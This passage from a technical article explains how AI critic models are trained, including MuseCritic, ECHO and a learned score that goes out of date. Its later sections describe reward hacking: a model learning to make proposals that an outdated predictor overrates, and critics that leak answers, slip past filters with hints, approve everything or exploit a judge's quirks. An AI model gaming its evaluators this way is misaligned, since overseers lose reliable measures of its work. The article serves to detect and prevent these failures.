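2. An audio model with 8 billion parameters learned to write similar critiques from the song alone.
3. That model wrote a new critique of every training song.
4. It then learned to predict the experts' ratings from the song and its own critique.

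Step 3 matters because Gemini had seen the ratings when it wrote its critiques. Those critiques contain strong clues about the right score, so a scorer trained on them would rely on critiques too heavily. For a new song, the model has to write its own critiques, so training on those teaches it how much to rely on them.

On 200 test songs, MuseCritic predicted ratings with a mean squared error of 0.232, compared with 0.288 for a model that predicted them directly from the audio. The two models differ in more than the critique, so this comparison can't show how much the text contributed. On 733 pairs of songs by other music generators, MuseCritic picked the one people preferred 71.35% of the time. The next best model reached 71.21%, a difference of one pair.

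This design ties the critique to the score by training the critic on comments that match the experts' ratings and giving the scorer the critique before it predicts a number. Neither step guarantees that the critique and score will agree. Gemini may have invented reasons to fit the ratings, as any critic given the score can, although Zhuang and colleagues checked critiques by hand. The scorer also receives the song's audio and might not use the critique. An evaluator could test this by substituting a critique of a much worse song and checking whether the predicted ratings fall.

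### Critics that go out of date

A critic trained on a weak model's mistakes may be of little use once that model improves. Early on, the model might write a date function that doesn't run, and pointing that out may be enough. Later, the function runs but handles one date format wrongly, and the critic has seen few errors of that kind.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ECHO, which trains the critic and the model it criticises at the same time. The model attempts a task, such as buying a product in a simulated web shop, and receives a score. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The model then makes eight new attempts, one using each critique, and both models learn from the results.

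If the first attempt scored $s_o$ and the new one scored $s_r$, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right).$$

This reward gives extra credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. GRPO removes some of this difference because it compares critiques of one attempt and rescales their rewards, but the rewards for the best revisions of the same attempt are still spaced more widely. Replacing this reward with a plain difference in scores lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's results from 90.03 to 86.69 on the web shop and from 82.88 to 78.55 on simulated science experiments.

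#### What happened when the critic stayed fixed

Li and colleagues also ran ECHO with the critic frozen. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Searching for answers | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
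| **Average** | **70.57** | **69.55** | **77.85** |

On average, the frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic, and on the science tasks it was much worse. (The paper reports that freezing the critic lowered performance by 9.25 points, but the drop calculated from its four scores is 8.31.) With a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic was worse than no critic only on the science tasks.

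The frozen critic appears to have started as an untrained model, so it may have done badly because it never learned to criticise rather than because it went out of date. Freezing a trained critic halfway through would better separate these explanations. Still, the training curves for the web shop show the frozen critic doing well early and falling behind later, as we would expect if it went out of date as the model improved.

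The trained critic's comments became more specific as the model improved. On the web shop, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The share of new attempts that fixed the problem named in the critique rose from 75% to 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made these judgments, and the 75% and 95% figures exclude cases it labeled unclear.

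Some earlier methods train only the critic. Li and colleagues compare ECHO with one of them, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which rewards a critique according to how useful the revised output is. RCO averaged 20.22 on the four tasks, while ECHO averaged 77.85. But RCO doesn't train the model that does the task, and that model scored 7.80 by itself. The gap comes mostly from training that model, so it isn't evidence that RCO's reward for the critic is worse.

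#### The prompt

ECHO's prompt bans praise and requires the critic to follow the official score. If the score is perfect, the critic must return "none". Otherwise, it may give only one or two brief suggestions about general behaviour, without referring to details of the attempt.

That last rule makes more sense in ECHO than in an ordinary refinement loop, though it seems to invite uninformative feedback. In ECHO, the model starts the task again with only the original request and the critique, so it can't see its earlier clicks and couldn't use a comment such as "your fourth click was wrong." The rule would be a poor choice for the date function, where the reviser has the code and needs to know which line to change. The increase in precise critiques suggests that the critic learned to follow the rule only loosely, or that Gemini labeled critiques precise too readily.

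The prompt can't prevent the critic from inventing reasons to fit a low score. The reward gives some protection, because an invented reason earns nothing unless it improves the next attempt.

#### When the score itself goes out of date

A learned score can become unreliable in the same way. Lin, Wang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models learn. Testing each proposal would have meant training a model, so GPT-6 Sol predicted the benefit from records of 100 earlier experiments. It gave only a number, with no critique.

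The team then ran real experiments to see how often the predictor ranked two proposals correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Early in training, the predictor was right 72% of the time. By step 128 it was right only 37% of the time, so choosing the proposal it rated lower would have worked better. GPT-6 Sol and its records hadn't changed, but the model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated.

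One example was a change to the optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's parameters. The predicted normalised gain was 0.7 to 1.25, but the actual gain was −1.46. Because the predictor kept rewarding this change, its share of proposals for that family of models rose from 30% to 79%.

In another version, the team stopped at intervals to test the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to the records. The predictor's rankings then stayed at least 61% accurate. Once the records included the real result for the optimiser change, the share of proposals suggesting that change fell to 8%. When the team tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain of the final model's proposals fell from 17.06 to 10.84.

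A designer can apply the same method to a critic. During training, the designer should periodically check the critic on the current model's answers, especially those with the highest rewards. A test set of old answers can miss the problem, because the critic may still judge those correctly.

### How a trained critic can cheat

A critic rewarded for good revisions can get that reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the critique. The reviser copies the solution, the score rises, and training reinforces this behavior, even if the critic never identified the original error. For the date function, the critic could ignore the existing code and write a new function.

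If the only aim is a working program, a corrected line may be the best feedback available. Giving only the correction is a problem when people read the critique to find out what went wrong, or when the reviser is supposed to learn from it. It also makes the critic's reward a poor measure of how well it explains errors.

Accuracy after revision can't show whether a critique explained a fault or supplied a replacement answer. Pairing answers with critiques of other answers can't show this either, because a critique that contains the solution to one problem will help with that problem and fail on another, just as a good explanation would. The controls in the TAIScore experiment therefore show only that the content of the critiques mattered.

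To check whether a critique leaks the answer, an evaluator can give it to another model without the question or the original answer, and ask for the final answer. The model could get the answer from "The total should be 42" but not from "The second step drops a minus sign." On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should compare the model's accuracy with random guessing.

The evaluator can also remove every stated answer and corrected line from the critiques, then run the revisions again. Suppose the reviser starts with 100 wrong answers:

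| Message | Answers fixed |
|---|---|
| "Try again" | 20 |
| Critique with stated solutions removed | 28 |
| Full critique | 60 |

The full critique fixes 40 more answers than trying again, but only eight of those extra repairs remain when the stated solutions are removed. If 55 repairs in total had remained, the explanations would account for most of the improvement. The evaluator should also read the edited critiques, because removing a solution can remove a useful explanation with it.

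Filtering answers out during training helps, but a critic can get around a simple filter. If the answer is 13, the critic can write that the result is a prime between 12 and 16. Running the first check on a sample of critiques throughout training would catch such hints better than searching them for the number.

A critic from the same base model as the reviser may also help simply by making a second attempt, since it sometimes solves a problem that the reviser happened to get wrong. The evaluator should then compare the system with one that uses the same amount of computation for independent attempts. Xi and colleagues made this comparison on MATH, taking the most common answer in each case. A given number of rounds of answer, critique and revision did better than three times as many independent answers, so their critic added more than extra attempts would have.

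When a judge supplies the score, training can also lead to reward hacking, where the critic recommends whatever the judge scores highly. Li and colleagues warn that ECHO's critic could learn a reward model's quirks. As in a refinement loop, the safeguard is a separate check that neither the critic nor the reviser can see.

When most answers are right, a critic rewarded for correct verdicts can also get most of the reward by approving everything. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers reveals this, and training on equal numbers of each removes the incentive.

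Finally, the critic may develop phrases that work on one reviser but mean little to anyone else. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of this but had no explicit safeguard against it. To check for it, people can read a sample of the critiques, and the evaluator can try them on a different reviser. The gain will normally shrink with a different reviser, since a critic should adapt to the model it helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points from the critic trained for it, and 2.29 and 2.75 points from critics trained for two other models. If the gain disappears with another capable reviser, the critiques probably don't explain the fault.
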